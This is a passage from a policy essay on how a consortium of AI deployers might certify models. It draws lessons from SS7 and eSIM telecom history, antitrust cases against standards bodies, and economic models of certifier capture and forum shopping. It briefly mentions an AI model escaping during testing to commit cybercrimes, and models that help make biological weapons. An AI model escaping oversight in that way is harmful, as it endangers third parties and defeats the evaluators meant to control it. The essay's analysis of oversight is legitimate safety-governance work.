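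SS7 (Signalling System No. 7) dates from around 1980. Phone networks use it to set up calls and to find subscribers who are travelling. When a German customer lands in Spain, for instance, the Spanish network tells the German one where to send calls and texts. The designers assumed that only a few established telephone companies would ever connect, so they included no way to verify who had sent a message or whether the sender had a good reason. As markets opened up, many more companies gained access, and some operators leased their access to others.

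Tobias Engel, a German security researcher, showed in 2008 that someone with access to SS7 could find out roughly where a phone was. At a hacker congress in Hamburg in December 2014, Engel and Nohl demonstrated that an attacker could also intercept calls and texts. These attacks use legitimate commands that networks need for roaming, so a network that answers them is following the standard and would pass a conformance test.

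Criminals exploited this in Germany in January 2017. They already had their victims' banking passwords, and used SS7 to redirect the text messages containing the codes that authorised transfers. O2-Telefónica confirmed the attack to *Süddeutsche Zeitung* that May and said it had come through a foreign operator's network. Customers lost money because the two operators trusted each other's messages.

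GSMA's guidelines for filtering SS7 traffic sort messages by who could have a legitimate reason to send them. A network should never accept certain types from outside. Others make sense only from a subscriber's home network or the network the subscriber is visiting, so the operator has to check where the phone is before responding. The advice is sensible, but no GSMA certificate depends on following it, and GSMA shares the detailed guidelines only with its members and partners. Its equipment security scheme, which Huawei passed, doesn't cover the connections between pieces of equipment.

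Regulators have mostly relied on persuasion. In 2017 an advisory council to the US Federal Communications Commission recommended filtering and monitoring, and the commission encouraged operators to follow the advice. In March 2024 the commission was still asking operators what they had done. Kevin Briggs, an official at the US cybersecurity agency writing in a personal capacity, told the commission that attackers had obtained the locations of people in the United States. The EU agency ENISA surveyed European operators in 2018 and found that the measures in common use gave only basic protection.

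Britain went further in April 2025, when its telecoms regulator, Ofcom, banned operators from leasing out Global Titles, the addresses that SS7 messages use, because criminals had used leased ones to track people and intercept their messages. Operators had a year to end existing leases, with a few exceptions.

The operators understood the problem and owned the equipment that could reduce it, but they had little reason to hurry. Filters cost money and can block genuine roaming traffic by mistake, while customers who are tracked rarely find out, let alone complain. Operators that leased out their addresses earned money from the practice that regulators wanted to stop. A careless operator could put other companies' customers at risk. These conditions are almost the opposite of those that made handset certification work.

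An AI consortium would have a gap like the one in SS7. Deployers might test developers' models carefully but never examine how they use those models themselves. A bank can connect a well-tested model to customer accounts without properly checking who is giving it instructions, and the bank's customers bear much of the risk. Other members would be reluctant to require inspections of such systems, because their own would be inspected too.

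### Why the cases give no failure rate

All of these cases came to light because something went wrong in public, so they cannot show how often telecom evaluations fail. Sawanobori's remark comes closest to giving a rate, with one failure in more than 1,500 certified batteries. Even if the count is complete and the batteries are comparable, a single failure gives only a rough estimate, with a standard 95% confidence interval from about one failure in 60,000 to one in 270.

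The count is also probably incomplete for faults that are harder to see than a fire. A list of sound telecom evaluations drawn up in 2005 could have included GEA-1, and academic researchers did not publish a full analysis of it until 23 years after its approval. Successes are just as hard to count, because when a test keeps a dangerous battery off the market, the failure is recorded in the manufacturer's files but not reported in the press.

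Someone could estimate the rate by re-examining a random sample of certified products in much greater depth. CTIA Certification has laboratories compare their results, which can reveal a careless laboratory but not a fault that all of them miss because they follow the same procedure.

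## Legal records: consortia used against rivals and customers

Outsiders can usually only guess why a standards committee decided as it did, unless a lawsuit or antitrust investigation forces its members to hand over their emails or testify under oath. Juries heard such evidence about two American safety bodies. The US Justice Department also collected it from GSMA, the mobile operators' association, but never had to prove its findings in court.

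### Operators and the eSIM

An eSIM is a SIM soldered into a phone. The phone's owner joins a network by downloading an operator's profile instead of inserting a plastic card. This makes switching operators much easier, which incumbent operators had reason to dislike.

GSMA began working on eSIMs in 2011 as part of an effort at ETSI, and wrote its own standard when that effort stalled. Makan Delrahim, then head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, concluded that operators controlled the process at every step. According to Delrahim (2019), *GSMA Business Review Letter Request*, a committee of operators set the requirements, and manufacturers and others then designed the technology to meet them. All participants voted on the requirements and the technology in a plenary, by simple majority. Another committee, made up only of operators from GSMA's board, then had to approve whatever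 the plenary passed.

The second version of the standard required every compliant phone to let an operator lock it to that operator's network. Delrahim saw no technical need for this. The standard also stopped phones from switching between profiles automatically, for example to find a cheaper network, and from using two profiles at once. The restriction on using two profiles at once had some technical basis. An operator that sells phones at a discount has an ordinary commercial reason to lock them. Operators could have negotiated this with each manufacturer, but they used GSMA to require the capability across the whole industry.

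In internal emails, a senior GSMA executive assured an American operator that "we are merely the vehicle for you, our members to use". Another listed constraints that manufacturers had accepted and wrote that in any other forum "very few of these points would be agreed to". When North American operators lost a vote on a more durable lock, they used their regional GSMA group, which had no other members, to try to make the lock mandatory in North America anyway.

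The standard was nominally voluntary, but PTCRB, the certification scheme that North American operators control, added it to its tests, and PTCRB's operator members had to agree not to distribute uncertified smartphones. Operators sold the overwhelming majority of smartphones in the United States, so a manufacturer that wanted a different eSIM would have put most of its American sales at risk. PTCRB dropped the requirement shortly before 2019, after the Justice Department raised concerns. The requirement is the closest telecom precedent for a pledge by AI deployers not to buy uncertified models, and it helped operators impose a rule that made it harder for their customers to switch to another operator.

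The Justice Department's inquiry ended without charges. GSMA wrote new procedures and asked for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it currently intends to challenge a company's plans. The department said it had no such intention. According to TelecomTV's *GSMA too good at representing interests of telco members*, GSMA called the letter conclusive evidence that the department had found no violation. That reading is generous, since Delrahim called the old process "deeply flawed" and reserved the right to act later. The department also promised to look closely at whether the next version of the standard kept the locks mandatory.

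Under the new procedures, a group open to all members writes each standard and seeks consensus. If members cannot reach consensus, a proposal needs 71% of the vote, as at 3GPP. A second group then approves the standard by separate majorities of operators and non-operators, much as in the Global Certification Forum. Operators can hold only one of the two leading posts in each group, and anyone who votes no must explain why. An independent panel hears appeals about any stage of the work. Only the second group can change these rules, so operators cannot do so alone.

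Delrahim particularly emphasizes balance, because openness and appeals achieve little when everyone with power wants the same thing. A consortium run only by deployers would have this weakness. However, requiring separate majorities would also give developers a veto like the one manufacturers have in handset certification. An AI consortium could limit this veto by letting developers vote on the requirements but not on whether a model meets them.

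### TruePosition and the committee chairs

TruePosition believed that manufacturers could dominate a committee too. It sold technology for locating people who call 911 from a mobile phone, by comparing when the phone's signal arrives at several points in the network. In July 2011 it sued Ericsson, Qualcomm, Alcatel-Lucent, ETSI and 3GPP. According to an account of the lawsuit on Business Wire, TruePosition alleged that employees of the three manufacturers had for three years used their positions as chairs of key 3GPP committees to favour a rival method, in which the phone takes the measurements. All three manufacturers had an interest in that method.

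Judge Robert Kelly initially found that TruePosition had not shown that the companies conspired rather than acted independently, but he let it amend its complaint, Courthouse News reported. Conspiracy is hard to distinguish from independent action in any standards dispute, because engineers may each oppose a competitor's proposal for their own reasons, including good ones. In August 2012 Kelly found the revised allegations plausible, according to the Benton Institute's *Three firms must defend mobile phone suit*.

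Kelly then refused to release 3GPP from the case. *Standard-Setting Organizations Can Be Risky Business for Their Members* (2013), a commentary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, explains that a standards body may be liable for what its committee chairs do with the authority it appears to give them, even if they broke its rules and it never approved of their conduct.

No trial tested the allegations against 3GPP or Ericsson. In July 2014 TruePosition and 3GPP jointly asked the court to permanently dismiss the claim against 3GPP, and the judge agreed. Later that month Ericsson (2014) announced its own settlement, in which it paid nothing and TruePosition withdrew its accusations of wrongdoing against the company. The case therefore doesn't prove that anyone captured 3GPP, but it is a warning about how much its chairs could do in its name.

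### Two men and a boiler code

The Supreme Court had established the rule about apparent authority 30 years earlier, in a case about boilers. A boiler that runs low on water can explode, so the code of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) required a device that cuts off the fuel in time. The code was advisory, but 46 states had adopted it. McDonnell & Miller had long dominated the market for these devices when Hydrolevel introduced its own. Hydrolevel's device waited briefly before cutting off the fuel, so that bubbling water would not trigger it needlessly. In early 1971 Hydrolevel won an important customer from McDonnell & Miller.

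John James, a vice-president of McDonnell & Miller, was also vice-chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *American Society of Mechanical Engineers, Inc. v. Hydrolevel Corp.* (1982), James and the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, helped draft a letter asking ASME whether a device with a time delay met the code. Another McDonnell & Miller executive sent it. ASME referred the letter to Hardin, who wrote a reply warning that the water might fall to a dangerous level during the delay. An ASME employee signed the reply without checking it. Hardin's reasoning was wrong, because a device with a time delay could still cut off the fuel in time if it was mounted high enough.

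McDonnell & Miller's salesmen told customers that Hydrolevel's device violated the code. Hydrolevel complained, and in 1972 ASME conceded that the code did not prohibit time delays, but customers remained wary. After a newspaper article in 1974, an ASME committee investigated, missed James's part in the letter and commended him for being forthright. His role became public in March 1975, when he testified to a Senate subcommittee. Before the trial, Hydrolevel sold all its assets, except the lawsuit, for salvage value.

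One exhibit shows why a company might value a seat on a safety committee. In November 1973, a McDonnell & Miller executive recommended keeping James on because he was skilled at persuading code-making bodies to "legislate" in favour of the company's products. The executive called this a planned strategy and cited a market share of more than 70%.

A jury found ASME liable, and in 1982 the Supreme Court upheld the verdict 6–3. ASME had argued that it should be liable only for conduct it had approved. The majority replied that this rule would encourage a standards body to know as little as possible about what its officials did. The Court noted that ASME had entrusted the interpretation to Hardin "without any meaningful safeguards".

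ASME had more than 90,000 members, and most of them presumably had nothing to gain from Hydrolevel's failure. But the two men didn't need to win a vote or change the code. Few of an AI consortium's requirements would be as exact as a phone's power limit, so the consortium would have to interpret them often. Its procedure for answering questions about them would therefore need as much protection as its procedure for writing them.

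### A packed vote on plastic tubing

In another case, the safety argument for blocking a rival's product was at least partly sincere. Builders run electrical wires through tubes called conduit, which in 1980 were almost always steel. The manufacturer Indian Head began offering plastic conduit and proposed adding it to the National Electrical Code, published by the National Fire Protection Association. The concern that plastic might give off toxic fumes in a high-rise fire had some scientific basis, but one of the association's professional panels approved the proposal, which then needed a simple majority of the members at the annual meeting.

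Allied Tube, the largest American maker of steel conduit, and its allies recruited 230 people to join the association and vote no. Allied recruited 155 of them, including the wife of a sales director. The steel companies paid more than $100,000 in fees and expenses, and group leaders used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell the recruits when to vote. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. Indian Head appealed to the association's board, which decided that the steel companies had circumvented the rules but not broken them.

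A jury found that Allied had broken none of the association's rules and had acted partly from a genuine belief that plastic conduit was unsafe. It still found Allied liable for subverting the association's process and awarded $3.8 million in damages, which US antitrust law triples.

In *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988), Allied claimed immunity because American law generally protects companies that jointly lobby a government, and many states and cities had adopted the electrical code almost unchanged. The U.S. Supreme Court denied immunity for harm the code caused through its own effect on the market, apart from its adoption into law. The Court reasoned that no government had given the association official authority, and that some of the people making its decisions had economic reasons to restrain trade. It added that following an association's rules is no defence if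 the rules do not protect the process from such members.

This matters for AI because a developer could easily have both sincere safety concerns and commercial reasons for objecting to a competitor's method, and so might a deployer that had built its products on one developer's models. Courts and consortia can't reliably separate these motives, so it is safer to limit how much any interested member can do.

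### Burners without gas

In the boiler and conduit cases, companies used a code against a rival's product, but nobody cut off anything the product needed to work. In its complaint, the manufacturer Radiant Burners (1958) alleged that two gas utilities refused to supply gas for burners without a seal of approval from the American Gas Association (AGA), which made its ceramic heater worthless to their customers. The AGA ran laboratories that tested gas burners and gave the seal to those that passed. Radiant Burners submitted its heater twice and never got the seal, although it said the heater was safer and more efficient than burners that had one. It also alleged that competing manufacturers and the two utilities had seats on the AGA committee that decided on approval.

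The lower courts dismissed the suit because Radiant Burners had not shown that the public had suffered. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed them in a short unsigned opinion, *Radiant Burners, Inc. v. Peoples Gas Light & Coke Co.* (1961). It held that a conspiracy to withhold gas was illegal by its nature, even if the victim was one manufacturer too small to matter to the economy. To decide this, the Court had to assume that the allegations were true, so the ruling does not establish that AGA's tests were biased or that the burner was safe.

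Courts have since become less quick to condemn joint refusals to deal. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), the U.S. Supreme Court limited automatic illegality mainly to groups that have market power or control something competitors need. In other cases, a court weighs the harm to competition against the benefits. But the Court still cited *Radiant Burners* in a footnote to the 1988 conduit case, observing that companies face stricter scrutiny when they act together to enforce a standard than when they only agree on one.

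### When deployers may refuse together

Deployers face fairly low antitrust risk if they agree on tests, publish the results and let each member decide what to buy. In *Consolidated Metal Products v. American Petroleum Institute* (1988), a federal appeals court held that a trade association does not break the law merely by withholding its approval, if buyers remain free to ignore its opinion. Similarly, under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, a standard is normally acceptable if participation is open, the procedure is transparent, access is on fair terms and compliance is voluntary.

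A binding promise not to buy uncertified models is riskier, because it resembles the old PTCRB clause and the utilities' refusal to supply gas. The risk grows with the members' share of the market. If five mid-sized insurers make such a promise, a rejected developer can sell elsewhere, but if most large banks, hospitals and airlines make it, the developer may lose a large part of its business. This is a problem for the proposal because developers would take the threat seriously only if the members had a large enough share of the market.

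The risk also depends on what the promise covers and who enforces it. A refusal limited to hospital use of models that failed a published test would be easier to defend than a ban on buying anything from that developer. Any refusal would look worse if members invested in a competing developer or resold its models. A consortium could not rely on the general argument that competition makes AI companies careless. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a similar argument from engineers who had banned competitive bidding because they thought low prices would lead to unsafe buildings.

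Members could each decide separately to require the certificate in their own contracts. That would look more independent, but a court might still infer an agreement if they had first discussed the requirement in a meeting. Each member would therefore need its own reasons for the requirement and real freedom to make exceptions.

Under the conduit case, American antitrust law also protects companies that ask for a restraint if it results from valid government action. Deployers could therefore lobby together for a law that forbids the use of uncertified models in intensive care, for example, even though a private agreement to do the same might be illegal. The state would then impose the consequences for lacking certification, as it did for phones when they required type approval.

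### Safeguards worth having

A consortium that wants to enforce its verdicts needs requirements specific enough for developers to predict whether their models will pass. Radiant Burners complained that AGA's tests were not objective, so AGA's committee could decide arbitrarily. Specific requirements are hard to write for AI because testers often have to judge whether a model's answer is dangerous or how the model would behave outside the test. When they do, written reasons and a second, independent review would help show that the committee applied the same standard to everyone.

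The boiler case suggests that nobody should answer a question that affects their employer's products, and that complaints should go to people who did not make the original decision. ASME also failed on the second point, because James had become chairman of the subcommittee by the time ASME considered Hydrolevel's complaint, and he suggested part of the reply. To prevent a repeat of the conduit case, a consortium could give each category of member, such as deployers or developers, its own share of the vote, so that recruiting 230 people would gain very little.

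American law rewards some of these precautions. Under a 2004 statute, a standards body can limit its antitrust liability to actual damages instead of triple damages if it notifies the government in advance, is open and balanced, seeks consensus, and offers due process and appeals. The statute also covers testing against the body's standards. But it does not protect the member companies, which would be the ones refusing to buy.

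Companies that want more certainty can ask for a business review letter, as GSMA did. Less general guidance is available since the American antitrust agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which Delrahim had cited in 2019, in December 2024. Even a favourable letter states only the Justice Department's present intentions, and a developer that failed the tests could still sue.

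### The victims who rarely sue

In all four lawsuits, the plaintiff was a company that said a consortium had excluded its product. Such companies know what they have lost and can seek triple damages. People harmed by a product that passed too easily usually have no antitrust claim, because their injury didn't come from restrained competition. They may be able to sue for negligence, but first they have to learn that the test was weak. The cipher GEA-1 satisfied the manufacturers, the operators and apparently several governments, so nobody with access to the evaluation had a reason to sue.

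Antitrust records are therefore much better at revealing good products that failed than bad ones that passed. They also hint that cautious lawyers could easily push an AI consortium to be too lenient, because a developer whose model wrongly fails may be rich and angry, while the victims of a model that wrongly passes may never find out.

Many excluded companies don't sue. Litigation is slow and expensive, and a small developer may prefer to change its product or leave the market. Others sue but settle before anyone has to produce the evidence. Even an official investigation may make little evidence public. The Justice Department closed one inquiry into the eSIM standard in October 2016, according to MLex's *DOJ closes investigation of GSMA, mobile carriers over e-SIM standards* (2016). The department revived the matter in 2018, according to Competition Policy International's *US DOJ ends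 wireless carriers probe with no charges*. Several of the most revealing emails date from the spring of 2016, and without the second inquiry they would probably still be private.

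## Theory: when a certifier stays honest and when buyers will fund one

Court files show what companies did when they had a motive and an opportunity. Economic theory predicts conduct from assumed motives, so it can be applied to a consortium that doesn't exist yet. A deployer consortium would have to give its evaluators a reason to fail a dangerous model even when somebody would reward them for passing it, and give its members a reason to pay the evaluators and act on their findings.

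### The price of honesty

*Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture* (Strausz, 2004) models a certifier that could sell false verdicts. In each period a new producer arrives with one product, whose quality only the producer knows. Producers of good products pay the certifier to reveal their quality, because buyers would otherwise offer everyone the same average price. Before testing a product, the certifier can offer its producer the top rating in return for a bribe. Buyers learn the true quality when they use the product, and if the rating was false they never trust that certifier again.

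The certifier stays honest if the bribe is worth no more to it than all the future business it would lose. A simplified version, which allows for the chance that nobody finds out, is

G ≤ p·δπ/(1−δ)

Here G is the certifier's gain from one false pass, p the chance of exposure, π its profit per year, and δ the discount factor (the value today of a dollar due next year). Future profits are worth δπ + δ²π + δ³π + … = δπ/(1−δ) today. Strausz's own condition takes this form with p = 1.

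Suppose an AI evaluator makes $1 million a year, δ is 0.9, and a false pass has a 20% chance of being exposed. The evaluator's future business is worth $9 million, so a false pass would cost it $1.8 million on average. Reputation will therefore keep it honest if it stands to gain no more than $1.8 million from a false pass.

Suppose a developer expects a new model to earn $1 billion a year, and a failed evaluation would delay the launch by a month, along with about $83 million of revenue. Even if the developer later recovers nine-tenths of that revenue, it loses $8.3 million, more than four times what it would take to tempt the evaluator. To resist an offer of that size, the evaluator would need a yearly profit of about $4.6 million or a 92% chance of exposure. It could also post a bond that it forfeits if caught, but the bond would have to be $32.5 million.

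The developer can offer something other than cash. Strausz notes that Arthur Andersen, the auditor that approved Enron's false accounts, allegedly received lucrative extra work. G can also come from somewhere other than the developer. A German laboratory that carried out 40,000 unreliable tests for mad cow disease seems to have done so mainly to save money.

### Which assumptions matter

Exposure is the weakest point when the product is an AI model. In Strausz's model, buyers discover the truth through ordinary use. A deployer will notice if an AI model invents invoice numbers, but not that it could help somebody culture a pathogen, because the deployer's employees never ask it about that. *Honest versus misleading certification* considers products whose environmental quality consumers cannot observe and concludes that certification can be honest only if the certifier cares more about social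 welfare than about profit.

Late exposure deters cheating almost as little as no exposure. A full analysis of the cipher GEA-1 took 23 years to appear. If an evaluator with the figures above were certain to be caught, but only after that long, the business it would lose would be worth $0.8 million today.

The formula also assumes that the evaluator's market is permanent. If there is a 20% chance each year that a new law or a government institute makes the evaluator's business obsolete, δ effectively drops from 0.9 to 0.72, and the limit falls from $1.8 million to about $0.5 million. This is a realistic worry because AI evaluation is a young field.

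Buyers must also be able to tell a lie from an honest mistake. Strausz assumes perfect tests and acknowledges that imperfect detection requires a more complicated theory. Good evaluators may avoid the models that are hardest to test if one missed danger would ruin them, but if buyers forgive misses, a corrupt evaluator can claim that its lies were mistakes.

The formula omits conscience and criminal law, so it understates how honest people are. It shows only how much temptation they would resist if reputation were their only reason to stay honest.

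Having deployers pay for evaluations would weaken a developer's hold over the evaluator, but deployers waiting for a new model could be as eager to loosen the tests as the GSM operators were in 1992.

Strausz concludes that honest certification requires high prices, sometimes higher than a monopolist would choose, because a certifier with thin profits has little to lose. Honesty is also easier to sustain with a single certifier. If four evaluators split the $1 million of yearly profit equally, the limit for each falls from $1.8 million to $450,000. Strausz suggests that the American law that separated auditing from consulting after the Enron scandal may have made capture more likely by reducing what an honest auditor stands to lose. That argument seems incomplete for AI, because consulting contracts can also be used to pay for leniency. A consortium could avoid the problem by paying evaluators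 generously itself.

Less precise results may also help keep a certifier honest. Pollrich and Wagner argue in *Informational opacity and honest certification* that they make a certifier harder to capture by limiting the bribes it can extract. A certifier could, for example, report only a pass or fail, though outsiders would then have less to check.

### Shopping for a verdict

Developers who can choose their certifier may not need to corrupt one. Lerner and Tirole (2006), in *A Model of Forum Shopping*, analyse how the owner of a technology chooses among certifiers that are more or less sympathetic to its interests. A tough certifier is less likely to approve the product, but its approval persuades more users. The owner therefore looks for the most sympathetic certifier that users will still believe.

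Users can be willing to rely on a certifier that favors the developer, as a small example shows. Suppose a model is worth −4 to its users plus an unknown amount that is equally likely to fall anywhere between −10 and 10. Without testing, the model isn't worth adopting, because its expected value is −4. A certifier that cared only about users would approve it when the unknown amount exceeded 4, which happens 30% of the time. The developer does better with a certifier that approves it whenever the unknown amount exceeds −2. The chance of approval then rises to 60%, and approved models are worth zero on average, which is just enough for users to adopt them. If the model's expected value before testing were −1 instead of −4, users would accept a certifier that approved it 90% of the time.

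So a developer with an attractive model can get by with a lenient certifier, even when its customers understand what it is doing. *The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations* (Chiao, Lerner and Tirole, 2006) tested a related prediction on nearly 60 standards bodies. Bodies that leaned towards technology owners demanded fewer concessions from them, such as free licensing of patents. This finding fits the theory, but it is a correlation and concerns patents rather than safety.

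A consortium run by deployers would be among the tougher certifiers. Farhi, Lerner and Tirole observe in *Certifying New Technologies* (2005) that a certifier's closeness to users makes its endorsement more trustworthy but may deter the technology's owner from applying. The developers whose models are most in demand would have the least reason to seek the consortium's certificate, unless its members refused to accept any other.

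Shopping does more damage when some buyers take verdicts at face value. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) models the agencies that rated mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis. The agency examines a security and proposes a rating, and the issuer pays only if it wants the rating published. As in the earlier honesty condition, the agency inflates its rating when the gain exceeds the reputation it expects to lose, but here the gain is the ordinary fee.

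Even when every evaluator is honest, a developer can hire several and publish only the most favorable report. Suppose each evaluator wrongly passes an unsafe model 20% of the time, and their errors are independent. A developer that hires two has a 36% chance of getting at least one pass for an unsafe model. With five, the chance is 67%. Bolton and colleagues find that two competing rating agencies can serve the market worse than one, even though two ratings should carry more information.

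Their model also predicts more rating inflation in boom times, when investors are more trusting and failures less likely, and for clients that bring repeat business. Both conditions fit AI well. In a sample of subprime mortgage deals they cite, 12 arrangers accounted for 80% of the business, and an evaluator of the most capable AI models would have fewer than 12 clients.

The remedies they examine are payment before the result, compulsory disclosure of every rating, and oversight of the methods. Upfront payment removes the evaluator's reason to inflate ratings, but clients can still shop around for a favourable one, so disclosure has to accompany it. Upfront payment may also make evaluators lazy, since they get paid whatever they find. A consortium could adopt all of this in its own rules by commissioning each evaluation itself and publishing failures along with passes. GSMA did neither in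 its equipment security scheme.

### Forty deployers and a $10 million evaluation

The economist Mancur Olson argued in the 1960s that people who share an interest often fail to act on it, because each gets the benefit whether or not they contribute. Large groups therefore need compulsion or some reward that only contributors receive.

Suppose 40 companies use the same model, a thorough evaluation costs $10 million, and the results would save each company $1 million. The evaluation is worth buying because it would save them $40 million in total, and an equal share is only $250,000. But if one company drops out, the other 39 can cover its share for about $6,400 more each, and the company that dropped out can still read the published report for free. If every company reasons this way, nobody funds the evaluation.

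Free-riding need not prevent an evaluation if one member is large enough to pay for it alone. A bank that would save $12 million should buy the evaluation even if the other members contribute nothing, but it will probably want to decide what the evaluators look for. Companies can also use a pledge that binds nobody until enough of them have signed. The GSM operators' 1987 memorandum had such a threshold. If a company believes that its signature will decide whether the evaluation happens, it is choosing between paying $250,000 and losing $1 million.

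The consortium could also share its results only with members, which would give companies a strong reason to join. But, as with GEA-1, the public can't be reassured by a report it never sees. A sensible compromise would be to publish the requirements, methods and verdicts, and give members the technical detail they need to protect their own systems.

Free riding will also affect which tests get funded. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) argue in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that an evaluator's finding should apply only to the version, use and setting examined, since risks change with the context. If they are right, a hospital can't rely on tests of other deployments, so it has to pay for tests of its own, and it gets nearly all the benefit. Each customer would prefer somebody else to fund tests of the underlying model,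 because those help every customer equally.

Insurers might collect the money for a certifier. Car insurers in the United States jointly fund an institute that rates how well vehicles protect people in a crash. Trout (2025) points out in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that three large insurers with 80% of the market could coordinate far more easily than hundreds of millions of drivers. Similarly, a few insurers that covered most deployers would find it easier to coordinate than 40 separate companies would.

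### How much revenue members can withhold

An evaluation changes a developer's behaviour only if ignoring it is expensive. A simple measure of a consortium's leverage is the share of the developer's revenue that its members can credibly threaten to withhold, which is usually much smaller than the share they provide.

Suppose a developer has $20 billion in yearly revenue, 60% of it from businesses. If members make up a quarter of the business market, they account for 15% of its revenue. Perhaps half of that pays for systems they couldn't move to another model within a year, which leaves 7.5%. If a third of the remainder comes from members that would keep buying anyway, the group can credibly threaten to withdraw 5%, or $1 billion a year. At a 50% profit margin, the developer would lose $500 million in profit. It should accept a delay that costs $100 million, but it would rather lose the members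 than give up a feature that earns $2 billion.

These figures are invented, but they show that the factors multiply. A weakness in any one of them reduces the total, so a consortium with many famous members could still have little leverage. Telecom operators lost much of their leverage when manufacturers began selling phones directly to the public. An AI developer that is short of computing capacity may lose little from a boycott, because it can sell the capacity members give up to customers on its waiting list.

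Members also need an alternative model. They can switch if a rival's model has passed and is nearly as good, but if every leading model fails, they have to keep using one of them or go without, and the developers know this. A consortium should therefore have the most leverage over developers with close competitors and the least over one that is far ahead, whose model may most need checking.

### Harm that falls on outsiders

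Even if the 40 companies solved all of this and acted as one, they would still fund the wrong mix of tests. They would buy a $10 million test for data leaks if it cut their expected losses by $40 million. Suppose another $10 million test checks whether the model can help a novice make a biological weapon, and would reduce the expected harm to the world by $500 million. If 1% of that harm would fall on the companies, the test is worth only $5 million to them, so they won't fund it.

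Members may still fund the weapons test despite these numbers, because executives have consciences and worry about their reputations, and an evaluator that already has access to a model might add the test for $1 million, which the members would pay. But they may be unwilling to act on the result. A bank that stops using an excellent model because its knowledge of virology is too extensive bears the whole loss, while nearly all of the benefit goes to other people.

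Trout draws the same line between accidents that hurt a company's customers, such as a coding model introducing a bug into a client's platform, and accidents that hurt third parties, such as a model escaping during testing and committing cybercrimes. Customers can punish a developer for harm to themselves by paying less or leaving, but third parties depend on the law because they have no purchases to withhold.

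### Putting outside harm on the buyer's account

One possible remedy is to change the law so that deployers must pay for all the damage their models do to other people. The weapons test in the example would then be worth $500 million to the members instead of $5 million.

Holding deployers liable would help where their own systems do traceable damage, such as when an airline's AI agent disrupts someone else's computers. It is poorly suited to weapons risks. A bank facing a weapons claim would block questions about pathogens in its own application, which would cost little and protect the bank but leave the underlying model just as capable for everyone else. A terrorist would also be more likely to use a public chatbot or a stolen copy of the model than a bank's customer service chatbot, so the developer is the more sensible target for liability.

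Companies also can't pay more than they own. Suppose a company has $5 billion in assets and a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing $100 billion in damage. The expected harm is $100 million a year, but the company can lose only its $5 billion, so its own expected loss is $5 million a year. Economists call such a company judgment-proof. Trout cites evidence from environmental liability that the problem is real and that compulsory insurance can reduce it, because premiums turn a possible future loss into a current expense.

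Trout, who works for an AI insurance company that did not fund the research, thinks insurers could help most in preventing rare, catastrophic accidents that hurt third parties. Deployers have least reason to test for these harms, so insurance would complement a consortium. Trout doesn't expect the market to provide this insurance unaided, and proposes a narrow legal mandate that leads to one specialised insurer, ideally a mutual owned by those it insures, covering a few major developers. Insurers have a mixed record. Some have paid for safety research and enforced good practice, while others have underpriced risks to win customers or settled for box-ticking. Insurance against accidents also can't cover people who mean to do harm, though a developer's liability for carelessly making an attack easier might be insurable if the law recognised it.

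Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, would make the duty a condition of a licence. Governments would set the outcomes they want, license private regulators that can achieve them, and require AI companies to buy regulatory services from one. In their worked example, a government expert group licenses testing companies only if their methods justify high confidence that a model would not help non-state actors make biological toxins. Developers could compare licensed regulators on cost and efficiency, while the government held every regulator to the same outcomes.

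This deals with outside harm, because the test gets paid for even if nobody wants it. However, the consequence now comes from the state, and the deployers' buying power hardly matters. Shopping also returns, since developers may choose their regulator and switch. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, hopes that competition among such bodies will help society discover better ways to govern. In the credit ratings model, competition had the opposite effect. The outcome here depends largely on whether the government can spot a lenient regulator and revoke its licence.

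*Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models that dependence as a game between regulators and AI companies. Regulators decide whether to invest in good detection, and companies observe the choice before deciding whether to cut corners. Paying regulators a bounty for each violation they catch fails because companies behave when a good regulator is watching, so the regulator earns no bounties to cover the cost of good detection. It works better to pay regulators unless they miss unsafe behaviour they should have detected. Someone then has to discover the misses, and in the model a vigilant government does this. A consortium could pay its evaluators on the same terms if it set aside money to re-examine some of the AI models they had passed.

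American states have begun to build parts of such a market. According to Kalkar and colleagues, California's 2026 law lets qualified organisations become officially recognised independent verifiers but does not require any company to use one. Illinois will require large developers to undergo yearly independent audits from 2028, which creates the compulsory demand that Hadfield and Clark consider essential.

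### What would prove the theory wrong

These models rest on assumptions about motives, and it is easy to build a persuasive one that is false. Their predictions are specific enough to check:

- Evaluators whom the developer chooses and pays will be more lenient than evaluators whom somebody else assigns and pays from a common fund. If random assignment makes no difference, the honesty condition is missing whatever actually keeps evaluators honest.
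- Leniency will increase with the client's share of the evaluator's income, and decrease when evaluators know that someone will recheck a sample of their work.
- Where developers can choose among evaluators and bury bad reports, more evaluators will mean more passes without safer models.
- A few large members will pay for most published evaluations. Forty companies each paying a fair share for years, with no contract or private benefit to hold them to it, would count heavily against Olson.
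- Developers will concede more to a consortium when a close rival's model has already passed.
- Without a legal duty, deployers will write requirements about leaks, errors and outages long before they write any about weapons. A consortium that dropped a popular and useful model solely because of the danger to outsiders would be the clearest evidence against the externality argument.

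## Field experiments and large datasets on auditors

Economists have tested several of these predictions in other industries. The best evidence comes from Gujarat, India, where researchers changed how industrial plants got their auditors and compared the auditors' reports with independent measurements. Studies of car inspections, supplier factories and websites cover many more cases but lack random assignment of auditors, so they are weaker evidence of cause and effect.

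### The Gujarat trial

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat ordered heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. Most of the smaller plants chose and paid a private firm, which visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and reported to the plant and the state regulator. The regulator recertified each audit team every two years, no firm could audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor that filed false reports could lose its certificate. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while proper sampling at a textile plant, the most common kind, cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors were evidently skipping measurements.

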